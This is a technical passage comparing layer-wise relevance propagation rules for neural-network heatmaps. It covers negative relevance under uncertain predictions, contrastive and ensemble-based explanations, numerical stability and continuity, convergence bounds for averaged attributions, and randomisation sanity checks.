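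## Negative relevance and uncertain predictions

In their 2017 review, Montavon and colleagues recommend α1β0 as the default for hidden layers, but suggest switching to α2β1 when a prediction is uncertain. Some inputs may then contradict the prediction, they argue, and showing them requires negative relevance, which α2β1 injects "in a controlled manner". They recommend the same switch to sharpen heatmaps that are too diffuse. They cite earlier experiments for the sharpening effect, but none for the claim about uncertainty.

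The advice assumes that uncertain predictions call for negative relevance and that α2β1 is a good way to supply it. The first assumption is mostly right, but applying the rule to a single neuron shows a problem with the second.

### How rival evidence reaches the explained score

A classifier is uncertain when its leading classes have similar logits, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. For one photograph in the paper by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the image network VGG-16 computes a logit of 16.87 for "zebra" and 16.28 for "African elephant". The gap of 0.59 makes the zebra only 1.8 times as probable as the elephant. But LRP normally starts from one logit, and the value 16.87 alone doesn't show that another class scored almost as high.

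Evidence for the elephant can lower the zebra logit only through negative weights. Training can produce such weights because each picture has one label, so lowering the zebra score when a trunk is detected reduces the loss. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that VGG-16 learned in this way "that a dog is not a cat", and that composites give negative relevance to contradicting features. Their evidence for this is visual. The localisation score they use counts only positive relevance, so it can't test whether negative relevance is in the right place.

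The network may instead have learned to raise the elephant logit when it detects a trunk and leave the zebra logit unchanged, which would have the same effect on the softmax output. Then no rule gives the trunk detector negative relevance in an explanation of "zebra", even if the network assigns each class a probability of 50%.

### A clear case and a close case

Suppose the negative weights do exist, and consider two output neurons without biases, each with one supporting and one opposing input. In the clear case, the contributions are +4 and −0.1, so the neuron's relevance is 3.9. In the close case, they are +4 and −3.8, so the relevance is 0.2. The negative share in the table is the magnitude of the negative relevance divided by the summed magnitudes of all relevance.

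| Rule | Clear case: messages | Negative share | Close case: messages | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −0.1 | 2% | 4, −3.8 | 49% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 3.9, −0.1 | 2% | 2.67, −2.53 | 49% |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.95, −0.05 | 1% | 0.38, −0.18 | 32% |
| α2β1 | 7.8, −3.9 | 33% | 0.4, −0.2 | 33% |
| α1β0 | 3.9, 0 | 0% | 0.2, 0 | 0% |

Under α2β1 the negative share is one third in both cases. The amount of negative relevance shrinks when it should grow, from −3.9 when the opposing evidence is negligible to −0.2 when that evidence nearly outweighs the supporting evidence. This follows from the fixed alpha described earlier. The rule is "controlled" in that the user decides how much negative relevance each neuron sends out, so that amount can't measure uncertainty.

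α2β1 does keep some information about the opposition, because it still divides the negative relevance in proportion to the opposing contributions. If the −3.8 came from two inputs contributing −3 and −0.8, the first would get almost four times as much negative relevance as the second. So at one neuron, α2β1 shows which inputs oppose the prediction most, but not whether their opposition matters.

Under LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, the negative share of relevance depends on the balance of positive and negative evidence. Epsilon shrinks all of a neuron's messages by the same factor, so it doesn't change this share, but it absorbs a third of the relevance in the close case and 2.5% in the clear one. Under the gamma rule, the negative share also depends on the balance, but less strongly.

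Because LRP-0 follows the balance between positive and negative contributions, it can be unstable when they nearly cancel. At an output neuron, the LRP-0 messages equal the contributions and change smoothly, but at a hidden ReLU they can jump. Suppose a hidden ReLU receives contributions of +4 and −3.99, and the gradient from the layers above is 1. Its messages are then about +4 and −4. If the negative contribution moves to −4.01, the neuron switches off and both messages jump to zero. The epsilon rule smooths such jumps.

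### From one neuron to many layers

A heatmap adds up messages along many paths, so the negative share at the pixels may not equal the fixed one-third. Suppose every neuron has contributions of both signs and no messages cancel. Under α2β1, one unit of relevance becomes 2 positive units and 1 negative unit after one layer, 5 and 4 after two, and 14 and 13 after three. The negative share rises from 33% to 44% and then 48%, and approaches one half with depth for any input.

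In real networks many messages cancel, and how much negative relevance remains depends partly on the image. Little remains if the supporting and opposing paths end at the same pixels, but the map can show a clear negative region if they end in different places, as they might when a dog stands next to a cat. An ambiguous photograph may therefore produce more visible negative relevance under α2β1 than a clear one. But the amount also depends on the network's depth and on where the objects are, so comparing two heatmaps wouldn't show which prediction was less certain.

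Samek and colleagues warn that the expansion behind gradient times input uses a reference point far from the actual image, which causes "spurious negative relevance scores". In a deep network, LRP-0 therefore also produces negative relevance that has little to do with rival classes. Samek and colleagues find that the separate positive or negative effect of each pixel is often hard to identify in convolutional layers, where they prefer rules that favour positive contributions.

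### When the sign misleads

Negative relevance turns positive when it passes through a negative contribution. Suppose a "dog" neuron lowers the cat logit and has a relevance of −1, and whiskers inhibit that neuron. Under α2β1, the whiskers receive +1 from it. The positive sign makes sense because whiskers raise the cat logit by inhibiting the dog neuron. But the heatmap doesn't distinguish this indirect support from direct evidence for a cat, and α2β1 assigns the full +1 even if the whiskers inhibit the neuron only weakly.

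Fixed shares can also give an input's relevance the wrong sign. Suppose a network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons, $A=x_1+3x_2=4$ and $B=0.5x_1=0.5$. The output is $A-B=3.5$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output to 3, so $x_1$ supports the prediction, and LRP-0 gives it +0.5. α2β1 sends 7 units to $A$ and −3.5 to $B$. Neither hidden neuron has negative contributions, so both pass on their relevance by α1β0. $x_1$ receives a quarter of the 7 from $A$, or 1.75, and all of the −3.5 from $B$. Its total is −1.75, so a supporting input appears as evidence against the prediction. As in the clear case above, α2β1 inflated a small opposing contribution, which here came from $x_1$.

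A whole map can flip if the explained logit is negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that the alpha-beta rule assumes positive activations, which nothing guarantees at the output. For an output neuron with contributions +1 and −4, the logit is −3 and the rules give:

| Rule | Input contributing +1 | Input contributing −4 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | −4 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Gamma, γ = 4 | −15 | 12 |
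| α2β1 | −6 | 3 |
| α1β0 | −3 | 0 |

α1β0 gives the only supporting input all the negative relevance, and the input that caused the low score gets none. α2β1 reverses both signs. Gamma does the same once $(1+\gamma)P$ exceeds $N$, and it divides by zero when the two are equal.

Negative logits are common. They occur when someone explains a class the network rejected, when a two-class model has a single output whose sign decides the class, and when a regression model predicts a value below zero. Using LRP-0 or the epsilon rule at the last layer prevents the sign flip. The layers below can still use α1β0 because their active neurons have positive sums.

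The flip also shows a problem with starting from a single logit. Subtracting 20 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the zebra's logit from 16.87 to −3.13 and reverses the sign of its α1β0 heatmap. Only the differences between logits affect the prediction, so it may be better to explain a difference than a single logit.

### Starting from a difference between classes

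All the standard rules are linear in the relevance they receive. With the input fixed, doubling the starting relevance doubles the heatmap, and starting from two classes gives the sum of their separate heatmaps. A single backward pass can therefore explain "zebra rather than elephant" if the zebra output starts with its logit and the elephant output with the negative of its logit.

This yields negative relevance even under α1β0. Suppose the last hidden layer has detectors for stripes, a trunk and legs, with activations 3, 2 and 5. The zebra logit is the sum of the stripes and legs activations, and the elephant logit is the sum of the trunk and legs activations.

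| Detector | Zebra alone | Elephant alone | Zebra minus elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Trunk | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Legs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 1 |

None of the weights at this layer are negative, so an explanation of the zebra logit alone contains no negative relevance here under any of the rules. In an explanation of the difference between the two animals' logits, the trunk receives negative relevance because it is evidence against the zebra, and the legs receive zero relevance because they don't distinguish the two animals. Below this layer α1β0 preserves the signs, so the trunk's pixels also receive negative relevance.

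The negative relevance now also grows in magnitude as the prediction becomes less certain. Without a trunk, the gap is 3, the zebra has a probability of 95% against the elephant, and the trunk's relevance is 0. With a trunk activation of 2, the probability falls to 73% and the relevance to −2. With an activation of 3, the probability is 50% and the relevance is −3.

The two classes have to enter with opposite signs for this to work. If the two logits are merged into a single output neuron that computes their difference, α1β0 at that neuron gives all the relevance to the stripes and none to the trunk. LRP-0 at the same neuron gives the correct values, 3 and −2.

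Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, introduced a version of this idea called contrastive LRP. They used α1β0 in every layer except the first, and found that the heatmaps for different classes of one picture were almost identical. To explain the class "zebra", their method subtracts a second heatmap, representing "not a zebra", from the original one. They make the second heatmap either by spreading the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the zebra's weights in the last layer. On pictures with both animals, the contrastive maps for "zebra" covered only the zebras.

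They also replaced a 9×9-pixel patch around the most relevant point with the dataset's average values and measured how far the true class's activation fell. On AlexNet, the average drop rose from 0.162 with ordinary LRP to 0.209 with the first contrastive version. On VGG-16 the gain was small, from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions, and another method, guided backpropagation, reached 0.448. Because the test covers only the most relevant point, it provides little evidence about the negative part of a map.

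Gu and colleagues set every negative value in the difference to zero in their published maps, which suits their aim of finding the pixels specific to one class. For an uncertain prediction, this removes the evidence for the competing class, which the signed difference would show.

Spreading the penalty evenly has another drawback. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a zebra score of 16.87 puts about −0.017 on each other class, so the elephant counts no more than any fish. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, construct a small network in which equal penalties cancel the relevance of the input that really supported the class and shift it to another input. They set the starting relevance from the predicted probabilities instead. For a target class $t$ and each rival $n$:

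$$R_t=\hat y_t(1-\hat y_t),\qquad R_n=-\hat y_t\,\hat y_n$$

If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the starting values are 0.24, −0.21 and −0.03. The serious rival gets seven times the penalty of the weak one. The values sum to zero, and they are the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to the logits. By linearity, the heatmap is a weighted sum of contrasts between the target and each rival:

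$$R=\hat y_t\sum_{n\neq t}\hat y_n\,(M_t-M_n)$$

Here $M_c$ is the heatmap produced by one unit of relevance at class $c$. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise concludes that back-propagation methods in general give a weighted contrast between classes when they start from the softmax output, but not when they start from the logit.

The starting values also grow with uncertainty. The target receives 0.25 at a probability of 50% and only about 0.01 at 99%. The finished maps don't show this difference, because Iwana and colleagues rescale each map to its own maximum and, like Gu's group, remove negative values. They report poor results when the target fills the whole image and when it plays only a small part in it, and they attribute the poor results for small targets to other classes overwhelming the target.

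### Explaining the uncertainty itself

A contrast between classes explains why one network favours one class over another. Uncertainty can also mean that several equally plausible networks give different predictions for the same input. This is separate from ambiguity between classes. Ten networks may all assign a picture 50% to zebra and 50% to elephant, so their predictions match even though the input is ambiguous.

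Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain such disagreement directly. They take an ensemble, a group of $M$ networks for the same task, and measure uncertainty as the variance of the predictions $y_m$ around their mean $\bar y$. They run LRP on every network and compute how the relevances of each pair of features vary together:

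$$s^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m-\bar y)^2,\qquad C_{ij}=\mathrm{Cov}_m\big(R_i^{(m)},R_j^{(m)}\big),\qquad \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}=s^2$$

The last equation is a form of conservation, which holds if each network's relevances sum to its prediction. Suppose there are two networks and two features. If one network gives the features relevances of 3 and 3 and the other gives 1 and 1, the predictions are 6 and 2, with a variance of 4. Each feature contributes 1 on its own, and their interaction contributes the other 2. If the relevances are instead 3 and 1 in one network and 1 and 3 in the other, both networks predict 4 and the variance is zero. Each feature still contributes 1, but the interaction contributes −2.

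A negative value here means that two features together reduce uncertainty, because the networks' disagreements about them offset each other. A single feature's own term is a variance, so it can't be negative. Ordinary negative relevance, which counts against the prediction, need not contribute to the uncertainty. For example, a feature with a relevance of −2 in every network adds nothing to it.

Bley and colleagues tested the method on seven regression datasets, with ensembles of ten networks and the gamma rule at γ = 0.2. They ran a pixel-flipping test on the features, recording the uncertainty instead of a class score. A lower area under the curve is again better. With only the single-feature terms, their method averaged 0.269, compared with 0.288 for ordinary LRP applied to the variance as if it were an extra layer. When they created the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly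 switches off neurons in one network, the averages were 0.354 and 0.398. Adding the interactions back to the single-feature scores made both results worse, perhaps because interactions are hard to assign to individual features and change as features are removed.

In one application of such explanations, ensembles learned to classify faces as male or female from images without eyeglasses. The uncertainty maps highlighted the glasses on test faces, but less strongly after further training on images with glasses. In another, networks predicted German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. High renewable production and low demand around midnight interacted strongly to raise the uncertainty, which suggested that the gap between demand and renewable supply was a main driver.

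A related approach is to examine how the explanation itself varies. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so each draw of weights gives a different heatmap. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, collect many heatmaps for one input and take percentiles at each pixel. A pixel that is positive at the 5th percentile is positive in 95% of the heatmaps. They approximate the Bayesian network with Monte Carlo dropout, so the method also works on ordinary networks that contain dropout layers.

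In one example, standard LRP assigns positive relevance for the class "castle" to the castle, but also to a lamppost and a car. Across the sampled heatmaps, the relevance of those other objects changes sign between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which a single heatmap would not show. In pixel-flipping tests on 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet photographs, the 5th-percentile ranking identified the most relevant pixels better than standard LRP did. The median heatmap was almost the same as the standard one.

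In a percentile map, a negative value at the 5th percentile may belong to a pixel that is positive in most of the heatmaps. A pixel is reliably negative only if its value at the 95th percentile is also negative. Bykov and colleagues describe a 5th-percentile map of a cancer slide as identifying both cancerous cells, in red, and non-cancerous cells, in blue, with high certainty. By their own definition, only the red areas are identified with high certainty. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) applies LRP to predictions of ocean dynamics and uses a symmetrical test, in which confidence in a data point's relevance grows if its sign is the same in every sampled network.

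In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between cautious and inclusive maps. They applied the epsilon rule to an ensemble of 100 networks, using digits pasted over photographic backgrounds. At the 5th percentile, all the positive relevance lay on the digit but covered little of it. The 95th percentile covered the digit far better, but only 77% of the positive relevance lay on it. On lung tissue, agreement with experts' markings of cancer cells rose from 0.596 at the 1st percentile to 0.720 at the 99th, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Low percentiles therefore suit a doctor who wants the safest evidence first, and high ones suit screening, where missing a small tumour is the greater danger. Bykov and colleagues present the spread of heatmaps as a description of how explanations vary, and don't claim that it reveals the network's true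 modes of decision-making.

### When to allow negative relevance

Negative relevance is useful for examining evidence against an answer, such as why a prediction was uncertain, why one class scored higher than another, or what lowered a score. For a choice between classes, the safest source of negative relevance is a signed difference between the leading classes, with LRP-0 or the epsilon rule at the output layer if a single neuron represents the difference. For a single output, such as a regression value, using either rule at the output layer keeps the negative relevance tied to the size of the opposing contributions. The covariance method, rather than negative relevance, addresses uncertainty that comes from disagreement between models.

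A negative region can be checked by removing it. If the region opposes the prediction, the score, or the gap between the two scores, should rise. In the two-input network above, this check would have revealed the error of α2β1, since removing $x_1$ lowered the output. Ordinary pixel-flipping can easily miss such mistakes because it starts with the most positive features.

α1β0 is the better choice when the aim is to show where the supporting evidence lies, especially in deep convolutional layers, where negative relevance is hard to tell from noise. Montavon and colleagues report that α2β1 worked well on the shallower network CaffeNet, but that α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. α2β1 may still be useful for sharpening a diffuse heatmap, as long as nobody reads the size of its negative areas as a degree of doubt. And a heatmap made with α1β0 needs a warning of its own: a blank area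 may be irrelevant to the prediction, or it may contain the strongest evidence against it.

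## Stability under small changes and repeated sampling

So far, stability has meant two properties. *Numerical stability* means that a rule avoids dividing by numbers close to zero, and *continuity* means that similar inputs get similar heatmaps. A third property is *convergence*, which means that the average heatmap over altered copies of one input settles after a few copies. A rule can have one of these properties without the others. For example, LRP-0 computed as gradient times input involves no division, but its heatmaps can still change abruptly between similar inputs.

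### Division by sums near zero

In a bias-free ReLU network, the small denominators of LRP-0 cause little trouble, because a neuron's relevance shrinks along with the sum of its contributions. They become a problem when a network has biases and the program leaves them out of the denominator. Suppose a neuron's contributions add up to 0.01 and its bias is +2. Its activation is 2.01, so with a gradient of 1 its relevance is about 2. Dividing by 0.01 then makes each message about 200 times as large as the corresponding contribution.

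The epsilon rule can cause the same problem if the small term ε doesn't have the same sign as the sum. With ε = 0.01 and a sum of −0.0099, adding ε shrinks the denominator to 0.0001. A neuron with a negative sum has no relevance if a ReLU directly follows it. But residual networks, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, contain layers that pass negative sums on.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, report that the epsilon rule overflowed on the residual network ResNet-50 unless ε was larger than 1, and that values that large gave poor explanations. They attribute the overflow to accumulated divisions by small values. But their formula omits the bias and adds a positive ε even when the sum in the denominator is negative, so the rule as Bach and colleagues defined it may not fail in the same way.

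Their alternative, relative LRP, divides by the number of inputs $M_k$ instead of the sum:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{M_k}\,R_k$$

A neuron with one unit of relevance and contributions of +3, +1 and −3.9 now sends 1, 0.33 and −1.3, where LRP-0 would send 30, 10 and −39. The messages add up to only 0.03. Nyiri and Gibaru describe relevance as conserved up to a factor, but this factor, $z_k/M_k$, differs between neurons. A neuron with a sum of 4 passes on 40 times as much as one with a sum of 0.1, even if both hold the same relevance. The rule therefore favours strongly active neurons at every layer. In residual networks it also has to rescale the two branches of each block before adding them, which again requires dividing by a total that may be small.

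In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, Nyiri and Gibaru kept the 15% most relevant inputs and set the rest to zero. The network classified 81% of the pictures correctly using the inputs selected by relative LRP, and at most 62% using those selected by any other rule tested. They tested the alpha-beta rule with α2β1 and the older α = β = ½, but not with α1β0. The test measures selectivity, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps stay the same when the picture changes slightly.

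### A network that outputs the larger of two numbers

Montavon and colleagues illustrate continuity with a small network that computes the maximum of two non-negative inputs:

$$f(x)=\max\big(0,\ \tfrac12\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\tfrac12\max(0,x_2-x_1)+\tfrac12\max(0,x_1+x_2)\big)$$

At the point (2.0, 1.9), the three hidden neurons have activations of 0.1, 0 and 3.9, and the output is 0.05 + 0 + 1.95 = 2. Swapping the inputs leaves the output at 2.

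LRP-0 assigns 0.05 units of relevance to the first hidden neuron and 1.95 to the third. The first neuron receives contributions of +2.0 from $x_1$ and −1.9 from $x_2$, which nearly cancel, so its effective alpha is 20. It therefore sends +1.00 to $x_1$ and −0.95 to $x_2$, while the third neuron sends them +1.00 and +0.95. The total relevance is 2.0 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and these totals flip when the inputs swap places. The α1β0 rule sends all 0.05 units from the first neuron to $x_1$, so the totals are 1.05 for $x_1$ and 0.95 for $x_2$.

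The change ratio in the table is the total change in relevance divided by the distance between the two inputs. The last column gives this ratio for (2.00, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.00), which are ten times closer together.

| Rule | Relevance at (2.0, 1.9) | Relevance at (1.9, 2.0) | Change ratio | Change ratio, closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (gradient times input) | 2.00, 0 | 0, 2.00 | 28 | 283 |
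| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 1.40, 0.43 | 0.43, 1.40 | 14 | 25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.10, 0.90 | 0.90, 1.10 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| α2β1 | 1.10, 0.90 | 0.90, 1.10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| α1β0 | 1.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Relative LRP, rescaled to total 2 | 1.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The LRP-0 ratio grows without limit as the points approach each other because of the discontinuity. The epsilon rule absorbs 0.17 of the 2 units and turns the jump into a steep slope, so its ratio levels off, near 28 with ε = 0.1 and near 280 with ε = 0.01.

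α2β1 looks safe in this table, but it has a jump elsewhere. At (2, 0.001), the first hidden neuron has a tiny negative contribution from $x_2$, and α2β1 assigns that contribution a full share of negative relevance. The result is about 3.0 for $x_1$ and −1.0 for $x_2$. At (2, 0) the negative contribution disappears. If the program then falls back on α1β0 for that neuron, the relevances become 2 and 0. A change of 0.001 in one input has moved two units of relevance. α1β0 and the gamma rule change smoothly here.

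α1β0 is continuous in this network because a neuron that has just switched on has little relevance, and the rule never sends out more than the neuron holds. A positive bias can weaken this protection. If a neuron stays active through its bias while its positive contributions are 0.002 and 0.001, swapping those two tiny numbers swaps shares of two thirds and one third of a possibly large relevance.

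Max-pooling has the same problem as the maximum network if all relevance goes to the largest input. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend sharing relevance in proportion to the activations, so that inputs of 2.0 and 1.9 get 51% and 49%.

They also tested continuity on a convolutional network for handwritten digits. They moved a "2" from left to right across the image and tracked the relevance in each quarter. The network's score changed relatively little, but the relevances from gradient times input and from squared gradients varied strongly. The deep Taylor rules, which use α1β0 in the hidden layers, gave reasonably continuous curves.

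### Shattered gradients

The jump in the maximum network occurs because one ReLU switches off as another switches on. A deep network has a huge number of these switching points, and two almost identical photographs may lie on different sides of many of them.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) examined how similar gradients are at neighbouring inputs. In feed-forward networks, the similarity fades with depth until the gradients are indistinguishable from white noise, in which one value gives no information about the next. The paper calls this shattering and treats it as a training problem, because many training algorithms assume that gradients at nearby points are similar.

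The problem is milder in residual networks, whose gradients still had some correlation at 50 layers, while those of the equivalent feed-forward network had none. The paper proves that in residual networks with batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations), the correlation falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ for $L$ layers, so going from 25 layers to 100 would only halve it.

LRP-0 inherits gradient shattering because it multiplies each pixel by its gradient, which may change completely between two similar photographs even though the pixel barely changes. A small epsilon removes only the noise from the most weakly active neurons.

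A larger epsilon more strongly damps neurons with small sums. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies ε = 0.1 at every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic behaviour. The resulting maps resemble gradient times input, but the paper describes the redistribution as smoother because of this damping.

### How widely a heatmap can vary

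Averaging is a common remedy for noisy explanations. It also arises when someone wants to explain a prediction across harmless variations of a picture, such as different staining colours on a tissue slide. The number of copies needed depends on how widely the relevance of a pixel can vary. If it always lies within a range of width $w$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of copies $m$ for the average to be within $t$ of its true value with probability $1-\delta$:

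$$m=\frac{w^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan derive such ranges in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. For a network with $n$ layers and one unit of starting relevance, the alpha-beta rule satisfies

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & \beta=0\\ 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \beta>0\end{cases}$$

With α1β0, the relevances are never negative and sum to at most 1, so each pixel's relevance lies between 0 and 1. With α2β1 and five layers, the range is $16\times3\times16=768$ wide. For a pixel's average to be within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability, the formula requires 185 copies under α1β0 and about 109 million under α2β1.

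These worst-case numbers are very loose. Each step of the proof tracks how positive and negative relevance contribute to each other, then rounds the result up to simplify it. Without the rounding, the same argument gives $(1+2\beta)^n$, or 243 for α2β1 and five layers. This version falls smoothly to 1 as β approaches zero, whereas the published formula stays above 16 for any positive β. Even the figure of 243 rests on the assumption that relevances of opposite sign never cancel. The figure for α1β0 is loose too. In a photograph of 50,000 pixels, the average pixel has 0.00002 units of relevance, so an error of 0.1 would be 5,000 times the average.

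The more useful result is that the formula contains no weights. The corresponding formula for the gradient's range contains the product of the weight norms of all layers (a norm measures the overall size of a layer's weights), which can be very large. Under the alpha-beta rule, doubling all of a neuron's weights leaves its shares unchanged, because the factor of two cancels. This independence from the weights assumes that the backward pass starts with one unit of relevance. If it starts from the logit instead, the range grows with the logit, which depends on the weights.

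The epsilon rule has no such guarantee. Doubling the weights makes a fixed epsilon relatively smaller and moves the rule closer to LRP-0. The epsilon rule also doesn't meet the proof's condition that each neuron pass on exactly the relevance it received. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that it fails even the weaker condition that all neurons in a layer pass on the same fraction. Conservation alone doesn't provide the guarantee, since LRP-0 conserves relevance but its effective alpha has no limit.

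For the gamma rule, Binder and colleagues need γ to be above 1 and large enough that every neuron with some positive contributions satisfies

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{\gamma}}<P,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>\left(\frac{N}{P}\right)^2$$

A γ of 100 therefore covers neurons whose negative contributions are up to ten times their positive ones, and a γ of 1,000 covers ratios up to about 32. With γ = 100 and five layers, the range is about 30. An active ReLU neuron without a positive bias has $N$ below $P$, so any γ above 1 is enough. In transformers and residual networks, neurons with negative sums can also have relevance, and they may need a much larger γ to meet the condition.

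### How fast averages settle in practice

Binder and colleagues tested how quickly averaged heatmaps converge on ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made altered copies of each, either by changing the colours and brightness or by adding random noise. For each photograph they averaged the heatmaps of 25, 50 or 100 copies, did the same with a separate set of copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. A rule whose averages converge quickly should give a small distance.

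They compared the LRP rules with squared gradients and with gradient times input, dividing the gradient method's median distance by the LRP rule's. A ratio above 1 means the LRP rule did better. In the 2026 conference version, the ratios against squared gradients ranged from 434 to about 250,000 for α1β0 and from 68 to about 26,000 for α2β1.

Most of that advantage is a difference in scale. Dividing every relevance by 1,000 would shrink the distances by the same factor, but the heatmaps would look the same. Binder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after rescaling each average to the same length. The bounds don't cover the rescaled averages, but this comparison is closer to what a user sees. The table gives the range of ratios across the three networks and three numbers of copies.

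| Rule | Squared gradient, colour changes | Squared gradient, noise | Gradient times input, colour changes | Gradient times input, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α1β0 | 2.0–4.2 | 1.1–2.0 | 5.1–6.8 | 5.5–8.2 |
| α2β1 | 1.5–2.5 | 0.5–0.8 | 2.7–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1,000 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–1.1 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.6–7.4 |
| Lifted gamma, from γ = 1,000 | 0.9–3.9 | 1.0–2.3 | 1.6–6.3 | 4.0–10.1 |

α1β0 keeps an advantage in every comparison. α2β1 loses to squared gradients when the copies differ by noise. The 2025 version of the paper gave somewhat different figures against squared gradients, 2.1 to 5.1 for α1β0 and 0.9 to 2.2 for α2β1. Against gradient times input, it had α2β1 slightly behind on EfficientNet with colour changes, at 0.9.

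Gradient times input is the more relevant comparison for choosing between the epsilon and alpha-beta rules because it is LRP-0 in a ReLU network, though the experiment didn't include the epsilon rule itself. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a ratio of 6 means that α1β0 needs about 1/36 as many copies for the same agreement, and a ratio of 0.5 means it needs four times as many. Squared gradients probably do better than gradient times input because they can't be negative. In signed maps, positive and negative values partly cancel when averaged, and rescaling then magnifies the remaining noise.

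These data also show that the bound for α2β1 is loose. Before rescaling, the α2β1 averages differed from each other about 2 to 12 times as much as the α1β0 averages did, whereas the formula would allow a range of about $10^{30}$ for a chain of 50 layers.

The gamma rule did badly at γ = 1,000 on EfficientNet and the transformer. On EfficientNet with added noise and no rescaling, its ratio to squared gradients fell from 0.9 with 25 copies to 0.4 with 100. Rare copies with enormous relevances could explain the drop, since a larger set is more likely to contain one. The 2025 version reported ratios above 2,000 for the same case, so the gamma figures warrant some caution.

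The lifted gamma rule addresses the likely cause by computing $(N/P)^2$ at each neuron and raising γ to that value wherever the user's setting is lower. This restored most of the advantage. The same authors' feature-removal curves also worsen when γ is too low. The experiment used only γ = 100 and γ = 1,000, so it provides little evidence about the values below 1 that are common in convolutional networks.

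### Averaging over noisy copies

Averaging can make LRP-0 itself more continuous. Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothLRP*, add random noise to the input many times, compute a heatmap for each noisy copy and average the results:

$$\bar R(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

They use 50 noisy copies with σ = 0.05. In the maximum network at (2.0, 1.9), this noise leaves $x_1$ larger than $x_2$ in about 92% of copies. The expected LRP-0 map is then about 1.85 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for $x_2$, and it changes gradually as the inputs approach each other. But an average of 50 copies still has a typical error of 0.08 for $x_1$, because each copy gives $x_1$ either about 2 or 0. Under α1β0 the error is about 0.008, so LRP-0 would need about 100 times as many copies to match it. Smoothing therefore works best for rules whose maps already vary little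 under noise.

Raulf and colleagues describe the visual gains from smoothing as "minor improvements" for every rule they tried, and the gains were most visible with LRP-0 and the epsilon rule. On 300 ImageNet photographs, smoothing a composite reduced the background noise in almost all cases. They also asked six people which heatmaps explained the label better. The six tended to prefer the unsmoothed version when it showed more edges and detail, which averaging often blurs. An averaged heatmap also explains the network's behaviour on images close to the photograph, which may differ from the reasons for its prediction on the photograph itself.

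Montavon and colleagues suggest shifting the image instead of adding noise. They compute heatmaps for copies moved by a few pixels, shift each heatmap back and average the results. This reduces patterns caused by noisy filters or a large stride in the first layer.

The variation that averaging removes can help detect adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Raulf and colleagues found that relevances varied more between noisy copies of an adversarial example than between noisy copies of an ordinary picture. With a threshold on this variation, they recognised 138 of 253 adversarial examples. They then turned the 1,000 pixels whose relevance varied most white, repeating this until the label changed, and recovered the correct label for 44 of the 138. They used the epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻⁹, which is practically LRP-0, so the result may depend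 on the same sensitivity that makes such heatmaps noisy.

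## Whether the explanation depends on the class and on the upper layers

The steadiness of α1β0 heatmaps is a drawback if they also stay the same when the target class changes or when the layers that distinguish the classes are randomized. Experiments since 2018 suggest that they often change very little in either case.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a randomisation test. The experimenter computes a heatmap for a trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. The experimenter then randomises the lower layers as well, one at a time down to the pixels, which gradually destroys what the network learned. A heatmap that stays the same can't depend on the randomised layers, and Adebayo and colleagues argue that it is no help in tasks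 such as debugging a model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy.

One variant randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the others. Another trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

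When the weights of the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 were randomised in 17 steps, plain gradients changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, barely changed.

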